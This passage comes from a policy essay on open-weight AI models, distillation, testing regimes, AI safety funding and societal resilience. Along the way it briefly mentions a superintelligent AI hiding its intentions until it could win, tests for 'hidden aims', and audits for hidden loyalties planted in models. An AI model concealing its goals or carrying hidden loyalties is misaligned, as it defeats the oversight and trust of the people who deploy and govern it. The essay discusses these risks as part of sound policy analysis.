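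They also defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that open models "enable sovereignty", meaning a country can run its own.

Recent events support parts of this case. The June directive showed that a single decision can cut many users off from a closed model. Hugging Face needed an open model when closed ones refused to help. O'Brien and colleagues could test data filtering only because they trained and controlled the models themselves, which supports the claim that openness helps people develop safeguards.

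Three days after the letter, Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't address either of his two main fears. The first is an authoritarian government with the world's most powerful AI, which it might train in secret and never release. The second is misuse or misalignment, and a ban on use by American businesses would be unlikely to stop terrorists from misusing the models.

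Amodei proposed three other measures. The first is to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and to act against chip smuggling. The second is to deter industrial-scale distillation. The third is to require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release, while exempting less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities. To be effective, the testing rule would have to cover China too, which Amodei thinks may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons.

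He agreed with the signatories that open models widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. He disagreed mainly about defence, because he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas making and distributing a vaccine can take years even in a good case. He wants tests to settle such questions, although pre-release tests can measure a model's capabilities more easily than they can predict who will benefit.

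Amodei's doubt seems justified in biology, where defence involves many slow steps. Even in hacking, the figures from Glasswing show that finding a flaw can be much faster than repairing it. But this delay is also a reason to give defenders early access, so the evidence doesn't support keeping everything closed.

### Do these remedies favour companies with the most compute?

Before the letter, Sacks had already accused the leading closed developers, which he called a "duopoly", of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Amodei's opposition to a ban answers the most direct version of this charge. A subtler version is that all three of his measures favor companies that already own a lot of compute. Chip controls stop foreign rivals from buying more of it, action against distillation removes a way to compete without much compute, and compulsory tests add a cost that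 large companies can afford more easily.

The elevenfold difference in compute between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gives a rough idea of what a crackdown on distillation could do. With efficiency gains of sixfold a year and no copying, a follower with one-eleventh of the leader's compute would take about 16 months to catch up, but K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5. If distillation explained all of the roughly ten months saved, stopping it would give defenders that much more time to prepare for each new danger, and leaders that much more time without competition at that level. The true effect is probably smaller, because copying may explain only part of the time saved.

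Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the leaders use the extra time. Repairing software and improving their safeguards would help, but using the time to lock in customers or, in the worst case, to gain political power would do harm.

The signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out data centres, and cheap models increase demand for both. Amodei argued in August that open models merely shift power to those with the most computing capacity. Each side can therefore accuse the other of helping the owners of compute, and both are partly right. Open weights prevent a monopoly on the model but not on the machines needed to run millions of copies. Amodei's measures could concentrate control of both models and computing capacity among American companies, while weakening an authoritarian rival.

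### Amodei's August exchange with his critics

In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily meet.

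Amodei answered in a post on X. According to Kahn, he said that both sides oversimplified regulation and that its effect depends on what the rules contain. He wrote that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow down frontier companies and help their smaller competitors, and that many of those rules exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power but attributed this to the cost of compute, not to regulation.

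Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that Amodei gave the courts as an example of an institution that decentralises power. Amodei wants rules that address the dangers of AI, limit the power of frontier companies and leave room for open models. He also supports a body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Such a body could take some decisions away from individual AI companies, but it might still favour established ones if they paid for it and chose its leaders.

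Sacks replied that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would create long queues and hold the United States back while China ignored the rules. He said that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize".

Kahn sides partly with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite plenty of regulation, though he concedes that big chains find compliance easier. But the analogy is a poor fit for a $5 million test. A kitchen inspection costs a small restaurant a tiny part of its yearly income, and few small restaurants would survive one that cost half of it. Amodei's exemptions would spare small developers this cost, but exemptions based on revenue or training spending could let a cheap, dangerous model avoid testing. His July proposal, which exempts models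 that lack dangerous abilities, handles this better, provided someone pays to find out which models those are.

### Designs that soften the trade-off

Someone other than the developer could decide who gets access. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. Several independent judges would be better, because they make it harder for one company or government to shut out its rivals. They could also make fewer mistakes. If one judge refuses 20% of honest applicants and accepts 5% of dishonest ones, a majority vote of three equally good judges whose mistakes are independent would refuse about 10% of honest applicants and accept fewer than 1% of dishonest ones. If any one of the three could grant access alone, about 14% of dishonest applicants would get in, which is a version of the unilateralist's curse.

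Appeal rights would help honest applicants whom the judges refuse. A refusal should come with reasons, and someone outside the company should review it. But the main attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so an appeal that took a month would have come too late. Defenders also need approval before an emergency and someone they can phone to lift a mistaken block within an hour or so.

Public funding could keep testing costs from driving out small developers. But if there were one $1 billion programme and one hundred $10 million programmes, full tests at $5 million each would cost $505 million, about a quarter of their combined $2 billion budget. That would be a heavy burden even if taxpayers or a shared levy covered it.

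Basing testing duties on capability would reduce the total cost. Every developer could first run a cheap screening test, at $50,000 each for illustration, and only those with worrying results would need the full test. If five models needed full tests, the total would be about $30 million, or 1.5% of the developers' combined budget. A 1.5% levy on each developer's budget would cost the large developer $15 million and each small one $150,000. The need for full testing would then depend on what a model can do rather than on the size of its developer.

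The screening test would need a wide safety margin, because a model may do badly only because it lacks good tools or further training. The test would also miss developers who train models in secret or are based in countries outside the agreement. Governments could use compute records and evidence of large-scale distillation to decide whom to check, without treating either as proof of danger.

The table compares these designs with blunter controls. Its entries are judgements about the likely direction of each effect, not measurements.

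| Control | Misuse | Misalignment | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company chooses who may use a dangerous ability | Falls while no open model matches it and defenders can make repairs | Little change | Rises |
| Ban on American businesses using Chinese open models | Little change, since attackers can ignore it | Little change | Rises, because competition weakens |
| Chip export controls | Fall slightly, because new abilities spread later | Slightly lower if fewer developers reach the frontier | Lower for rival states, higher for companies that keep their chips |
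| Action against distillation | Falls for a time | Uncertain, since followers copy fewer flaws but leaders face less scrutiny | Rises among leading developers |
| Compulsory tests at each developer's expense | Falls | Falls if the tests reveal hidden aims | Rises, because small firms leave |
| The same tests with an exemption for small firms | Falls less as capability gets cheaper | Falls less for the same reason | Little change |
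| Several independent parties control access | Falls if a majority must agree | Falls if the parties can also test the model | Lower than with one gatekeeper |
| Publicly funded testing | Falls if the tests are quick and thorough | Falls if testers get enough access | Lower than with private costs, though the state gains influence |
| Fast appeals and approval in advance | Falls if more defenders get help, rises if attackers deceive the reviewers | Little change | Falls |
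| Duties that depend on capability | Falls, including for small developers | Falls if the tests cover misalignment | Little change if the public pays |
| A review date for each restriction | Little change once open models have caught up | Little change | Falls |

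## Spending records and how safety money should be divided

Restricting a dangerous model gives defenders a few months, but they can't do much in that time unless somebody has already paid for staff, equipment and plans. Funding for AI safety has grown very quickly since 2024, though much of the money in the headlines has only been pledged, and some of it appears in more than one total.

### Pledges, commitments and payments

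When a funder makes a pledge, it announces what it intends to give, perhaps over many years. A commitment means the funder has chosen a recipient and agreed a sum, but the money may come later, often in instalments.

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had already passed $150 million in 2026 when it published that year's figures. Some grants cover several years, such as Epoch AI's three-year, $68 million grant, so researchers won't spend the whole $1 billion in 2026 even if Coefficient Giving commits it.

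The gap between money pledged and money paid is far larger at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. It paid out about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In October 2025, it pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience together. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Taylor, expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across four programmes, only one of which is resilience. The head of that programme, Zaremba, later wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, or about 0.5% of the $25 billion. The programme also covers AI's effects on young people. Other money from the pledge has little to do with AI risk, such as the more than $125 million in grants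 for scientific datasets described in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026).

British public grants are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched an international fund for alignment research in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the fund's first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* shows that this total includes OpenAI's donation, so adding the $7.5 million to it would count the donation twice. AISI has awarded far less for resilience specifically. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most.

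Industry has a joint fund too. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 recipients had received more than $5 million, partly for work on biosecurity and cybersecurity. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, another philanthropic organisation, directed more than $60 million in 2025. The bulletin has no figure for Coefficient Giving's non-public AI safety grants, so totals based on public lists are probably too low.

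Government budgets for health and cybersecurity are harder to classify. A stockpile of masks would reduce the damage from an AI-assisted pandemic even if officials bought it for influenza. Counting every such purchase as AI safety makes spending look enormous, while counting none makes society look less prepared than it is. Much less money goes specifically to AI safety than to building AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. That is about 200 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year.

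### Adapting to capabilities that have spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Testing rules and restricted releases act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the other three, once the capability exists and has spread.

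Bernardi and colleagues name three kinds of adaptation: avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write fake emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can hide employees' contact details to make the attempt harder (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and require a second person to approve access to secret files (defence). It can plant false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't trust what he has stolen (remedy).

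The table applies the same categories to two larger dangers, a grid attack and a pandemic. Most of the grid measures come from Bernardi and colleagues, and most of the pandemic measures come from Zaremba's list of priorities.

| | Attack on a power grid | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Agreements between states to track down and prosecute attackers | Controls on equipment and biological materials |
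| Defend | AI tools that find and repair flaws, and networks for sharing warnings | Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid | Treatments and vaccines |

Society has to keep choosing such measures as models improve. Bernardi and colleagues describe a repeating cycle with three steps: identify and assess the risks, find and compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. A water company might learn that new models can find flaws in its pump controllers, compare the cost of replacing them with that of disconnecting them from the internet, make the change, and then hire testers to attack the system. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to go through this cycle. Carrying out a response can be slow. In their example of smoking, governments took decades to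 act after the harm was widely understood.

They also make a comparison with climate policy, where the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimates that 27% of finance goes to adaptation and most of the rest to cutting emissions. This shows that a field can spend heavily on prevention and still set aside a substantial part of its budget in case prevention fails. The 27% figure is not a target for AI, because the right share depends on what each kind of work achieves.

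The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that efforts to build resilience are uneven, and that many measures are at an early stage or have had no systematic evaluation. Targeted measures are also hard to design without knowing which risks are most likely. AI developers bear only part of the harm their systems might do, so they have limited reason to pay for society's defences.

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose assessing a whole country's vulnerability, its ability to cope with a shock, and its longer-term ability to adapt. In a trial on Australia, they found possible weaknesses in medical stockpiles, checks on purchases of dangerous materials and the government's own cybersecurity. But they couldn't tell whether Australia was resilient enough overall, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Some indicators are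 also very indirect. For example, the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a site for sharing code, may be a poor guide to how many of them could defend a power station.

### Subsidised cyber defence

In September 2026, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its hacking-defence models, along with training and technical support. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company wants recipients to use it all within six months. OpenAI will prioritise organisations with small security budgets, such as water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments and community banks.

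The $1 billion is mostly the advertised price of OpenAI's own services, so it shouldn't be counted together with cash grants. If, for illustration, running the models and training the users costs OpenAI 40% of that price, the programme costs it $400 million. The programme may also bring OpenAI paying customers once the subsidy ends. But a utility that couldn't otherwise afford the tools still benefits.

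Access can begin quickly, but repairs take longer, as the backlog under Anthropic's Project Glasswing showed. OpenAI has recognised this problem and plans a pilot for local governments and water systems that combines access with guided training.

The evidence so far comes from OpenAI, which sells the technology. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. OpenAI says the recipients used this help to check code, write patches and confirm the repairs without interrupting water service. It doesn't say how many flaws they fixed or how similar utilities managed without help. A fairer test would be to choose at random which eligible utilities get access first, then pay the same testers to attack both groups' systems six months later. If OpenAI can't train every utility at once anyway, the trial would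 delay very few of them.

### A vaccine in 100 days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) aims to have a vaccine ready about 100 days after scientists recognise a new threat, a goal it calls the 100 Days Mission. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. AI may shorten some of the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that gives approved developers and government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a restricted model for the life sciences. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that CEPI is using the model in its 100 Days Mission.

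The lead time is much longer than 100 days, because factories, trial sites and experience with related viruses have to exist beforehand. The world can be unprepared even for a familiar disease. When the World Health Organization declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in May 2026, no vaccine was licensed for that strain.

Most of the cost is in keeping all this ready. Suppose that takes $300 million a year and a dangerous outbreak comes once a decade. Readiness would then cost $3 billion per outbreak, before anyone makes a dose. Governments may be reluctant to pay for factories that stand idle most years, but a fast response depends on that idle capacity.

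If cases in an epidemic double every week, one case becomes about 20,000 in a hundred days. If protective equipment and cleaner air slow the doubling to once every three weeks, one case becomes about 27. Measures like these, which work against any airborne germ, could prevent many infections while scientists develop a vaccine, provided the equipment is already in place.

### Lead times and the head start

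Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after roughly four to eight months. If defenders start work when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and attackers get it only when an open model catches up, the gap in protection is

unprotected time = time needed to prepare − open-weight lag

The table uses rough, illustrative preparation times.

| Measure | Time to prepare | Unprotected with a 4-month lag | Unprotected with an 8-month lag |
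|---|---|---|---|
| Install a finished security update | 1 month | None | None |
| Train a utility's staff to find and repair flaws | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| Replace a hospital's vulnerable computer system | 24 months | 20 months | 16 months |
| Build vaccine factories and a network of trial sites | 60 months | 56 months | 52 months |

A longer lag therefore helps most with quick measures. Doubling it from four months to eight closes the utility's gap but hardly helps with the vaccine factories, which governments have to start building years before any model is dangerous. This is another reason a head start for defenders helps more in hacking than in biology.

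Funders' procedures can use up much of the lag. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a fund that awards between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. Its stated stages, from first application to first meeting, take about ten to twelve weeks in total, plus the time needed to sign the agreement. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, so a small organisation has to find the first wages elsewhere. By contrast, 12 days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Faster decisions carry a greater risk of funding something useless, but when a project has four months to make a difference, spending ten weeks choosing it also reduces what it can achieve.

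Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than the same money in two years, because organisations need time to hire people and make plans. Its own work is limited mainly by staff time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that handling the cyber threats that followed Mythos could prepare society for later generations of models, and that government preparations for AI-enabled terrorism may be especially important in the coming months.

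### Dividing a budget under uncertainty

Suppose a funder can pay either for governance of frontier developers, such as independent testing of their models, or for resilience. The right choice depends partly on whether capability will decouple from compute. With invented numbers, a dollar has these effects:

| | Compute stays decisive | Capability decouples from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier governance | Prevents 4 units of harm | Prevents 1 unit |
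| Resilience | Prevents 2 units | Prevents 3 units |

If p is the probability of decoupling, the expected benefits per dollar are

frontier governance = 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p

resilience = 2(1 − p) + 3p = 2 + p

The two are equal at p = 50%, when each prevents 2.5 units. Frontier governance prevents more when p is lower, and resilience prevents more when p is higher.

That break-even point depends heavily on the invented numbers. The 2 units assumed for resilience in the first case may be too low, because dangerous capability can become cheap even if compute still decides who leads. If resilience prevents 3 units in both cases, it becomes the better buy once the chance of decoupling exceeds 33%. A funder's choice therefore depends on more than its estimate of decoupling.

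The calculation also assumes that the hundredth million dollars does as much good as the first, but in practice the best projects and people get funded first. If the benefit from each field instead rises with the square root of its funding, so that four times the money does twice the good, the best division is in proportion to the squares of the two expected values.

| Chance of decoupling | Value of frontier governance | Value of resilience | Best share for frontier governance, constant returns | Best share, diminishing returns |
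|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 | 2.2 | 100% | 70% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | Any share | 50% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0% | 25% |

A small change in belief around 50% moves the whole budget if returns are constant, but if returns diminish, even a change from 20% to 80% moves less than half of it. With diminishing returns, an even split at 50% prevents about 41% more harm than putting everything into one field.

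A funder also has to consider what others already spend. If frontier governance receives $300 million and resilience $100 million, and the two are equally valuable, a new funder with $100 million should give it all to resilience. The public figures overlap, so a funder that counts the whole $25 billion pledge as resilience money would wrongly conclude that resilience is well funded.

Lead times are another reason to start resilience work early. Suppose this work does half as much good if it starts late, preventing 1 unit if compute stays decisive and 1.5 if it doesn't. On the constant-returns version, resilience is then the better choice only if the chance of decoupling exceeds about 86%. At 80%, early resilience work prevents 2.8 units per dollar, while late work prevents only 1.4, less than the 1.6 from frontier governance. A funder that waits for proof of decoupling may therefore learn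 too late that resilience was the better choice.

Better forecasts would be valuable for the same reason. At p = 50%, a funder that knew in advance which case it faced would prevent an average of 3.5 units per dollar instead of 2.5. With $100 million to give and constant returns, it could spend up to about $28 million on learning this and still prevent more than it would have without knowing. No forecast will be perfect, but the potential gain supports paying organisations such as Epoch AI to measure how capability depends on compute.

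### Frontier developers or everyone else

Frontier developers generally encounter new dangers first. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Society can't begin the adaptation cycle without that kind of information, so some spending on frontier governance also makes resilience work more effective. Frontier developers are few, so they are easier to inspect than thousands of small companies, and the worst documented accidents so far happened at some of them. If followers copy a leader's models, removing a flaw from the original may also keep it out of the copies.

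The companies can afford to pay for much of this themselves. If a developer would have covered 60% of a $10 million testing project anyway, a grant for the full amount adds only $4 million of work. But a tester who depends on the developer's money has a reason to be lenient. Donors can therefore add the most by funding independent scrutiny, such as the work of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

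The case for moving money to resilience measures starts with the growing number of AI developers. Bernardi and colleagues argue that as costs fall, controls on dangerous capabilities would have to cover ever smaller developers and eventually perhaps individual citizens, which would be impractical and undesirable. Resilience measures still work when the developer is anonymous, abroad or careless. They also let scientists keep using capable biology models and make it safer to publish open weights. Many of them also help against ordinary criminals and natural diseases, so the money isn't wasted if AI turns out less dangerous than expected.

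Zaremba adds that large companies can afford to protect their systems with new AI tools, but other important organisations have far fewer resources and will struggle to deploy such defences in time. A donor who pays for a local water company's repairs is therefore less likely to replace money that someone else would have spent.

The weaknesses of this case are the lack of evidence that resilience measures work and the size of the task. Even $1 billion spread over 100,000 organisations is only $10,000 each, which might pay for an inspection but not for a new control system. Donors could instead pay for trials and shared tools, and leave the large bills to governments and the owners of the systems.

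### Checks on state power

Neither kind of spending does much to stop a state from turning AI against its own citizens. A head of state could fill the army with robots that obey only him even if every frontier model passed its safety tests and every hospital had backup power.

In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing and says it knows of only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, who work on the AI-specific risk. If, for illustration, there are 40 of them and each costs $250,000 a year, the field costs $10 million a year, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. In the example with diminishing returns, a third field that prevents 2 units in both cases should get about 24% of the budget at p = 50%, even though it is worth less per dollar than either of the others when returns are constant.

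A small field may still lack good projects. 80,000 Hours thinks audits for hidden loyalties and better security inside AI companies are promising, but says it is too early to know what works. Other possible projects include technical advisers for courts and legislatures, and work on the military AI safeguards that Forethought recommends. Such work could also backfire, because researchers who study how to hide a loyalty in a model, to help auditors find it, might teach a plotter the method. For now, 80,000 Hours recommends that most people keep the risk in mind and leave direct work to those well placed to do it.

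Cheap capability may reduce part of this problem. 80,000 Hours accepts that many more companies might reach the frontier if progress depended less on expensive training. But as the coup scenarios showed, that would hinder a company seeking power more than it would hinder a head of state. As capability gets cheaper, more of the money for checks on power should therefore go towards checks on the state.

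Independent donors may be especially important here. A government has little reason to pay for limits on its own leader, although legislatures do fund courts and auditors. The OpenAI Foundation is not an obvious funder of checks on AI companies either, because its wealth comes largely from its OpenAI stake, which Observer valued at around $130 billion in March 2026.

### Waiting for a first attack

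Political influence is also limited, and Scott Alexander thinks safety advocates should save it. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues against fighting for a ban on open-weight models now. He writes that people resent even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened, but after the first shock they demand action and may overreact. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the Hugging Face incident. On his argument, advocates should press for action in advance only when the first shock would come too late.

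A takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because the AI would try to hide its intentions until it could win. Alexander thinks criminal hacking doesn't meet it, because although hackers with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He also expects a small biological attack to prompt governments to act before a catastrophic one. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and familiar agents such as anthrax and ricin are hard to use on a large scale.

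Alexander's own counterargument is that AI may improve too fast for a small attack to come first. The chance of this depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If attempted attacks happen at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes two years to go from doubling their deadliness to multiplying it by a thousand, there is a 37% chance that nobody tries in between. If AI takes six months, the chance is 78%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more common too. If they became four times as frequent, the two figures would fall to 2% and 37%. He also expects hacking alone to get people's attention.

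Even an attempted attack may not serve as a warning. Investigators have to discover it and learn that AI helped, and it has to be serious enough to frighten voters without being the catastrophe itself.

The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how people respond. OpenAI made its $1 billion offer to cyber defenders about six weeks after admitting its role in the attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI had faced greater scrutiny since the attack, and that more than 100 companies had warned the previous week that time to strengthen defences was running short. It is uncertain whether the attack caused the offer, since the new models also gave OpenAI good reason to act. A voluntary offer is also much easier to arrange than a law that the company's competitors oppose.

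Alexander's argument is about when to fight for a ban, and is a much weaker reason to delay spending. A parliament can pass a ban within weeks of an attack, but a vaccine factory takes longer to build. Few people object to better hospital computers or stocks of masks, so paying for them early uses up little political influence. Funders could follow his advice on open weights and still start slow projects such as vaccine factories now.

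They could also pay lawyers to draft an emergency-powers law in advance, to limit the overreaction he predicts. A government that writes one in the week after an attack may give itself far more control over AI than it needs and keep that control permanently. A law written beforehand could limit the powers to the models and materials involved, let a court review each use, and expire after six months unless the legislature voted to renew it.
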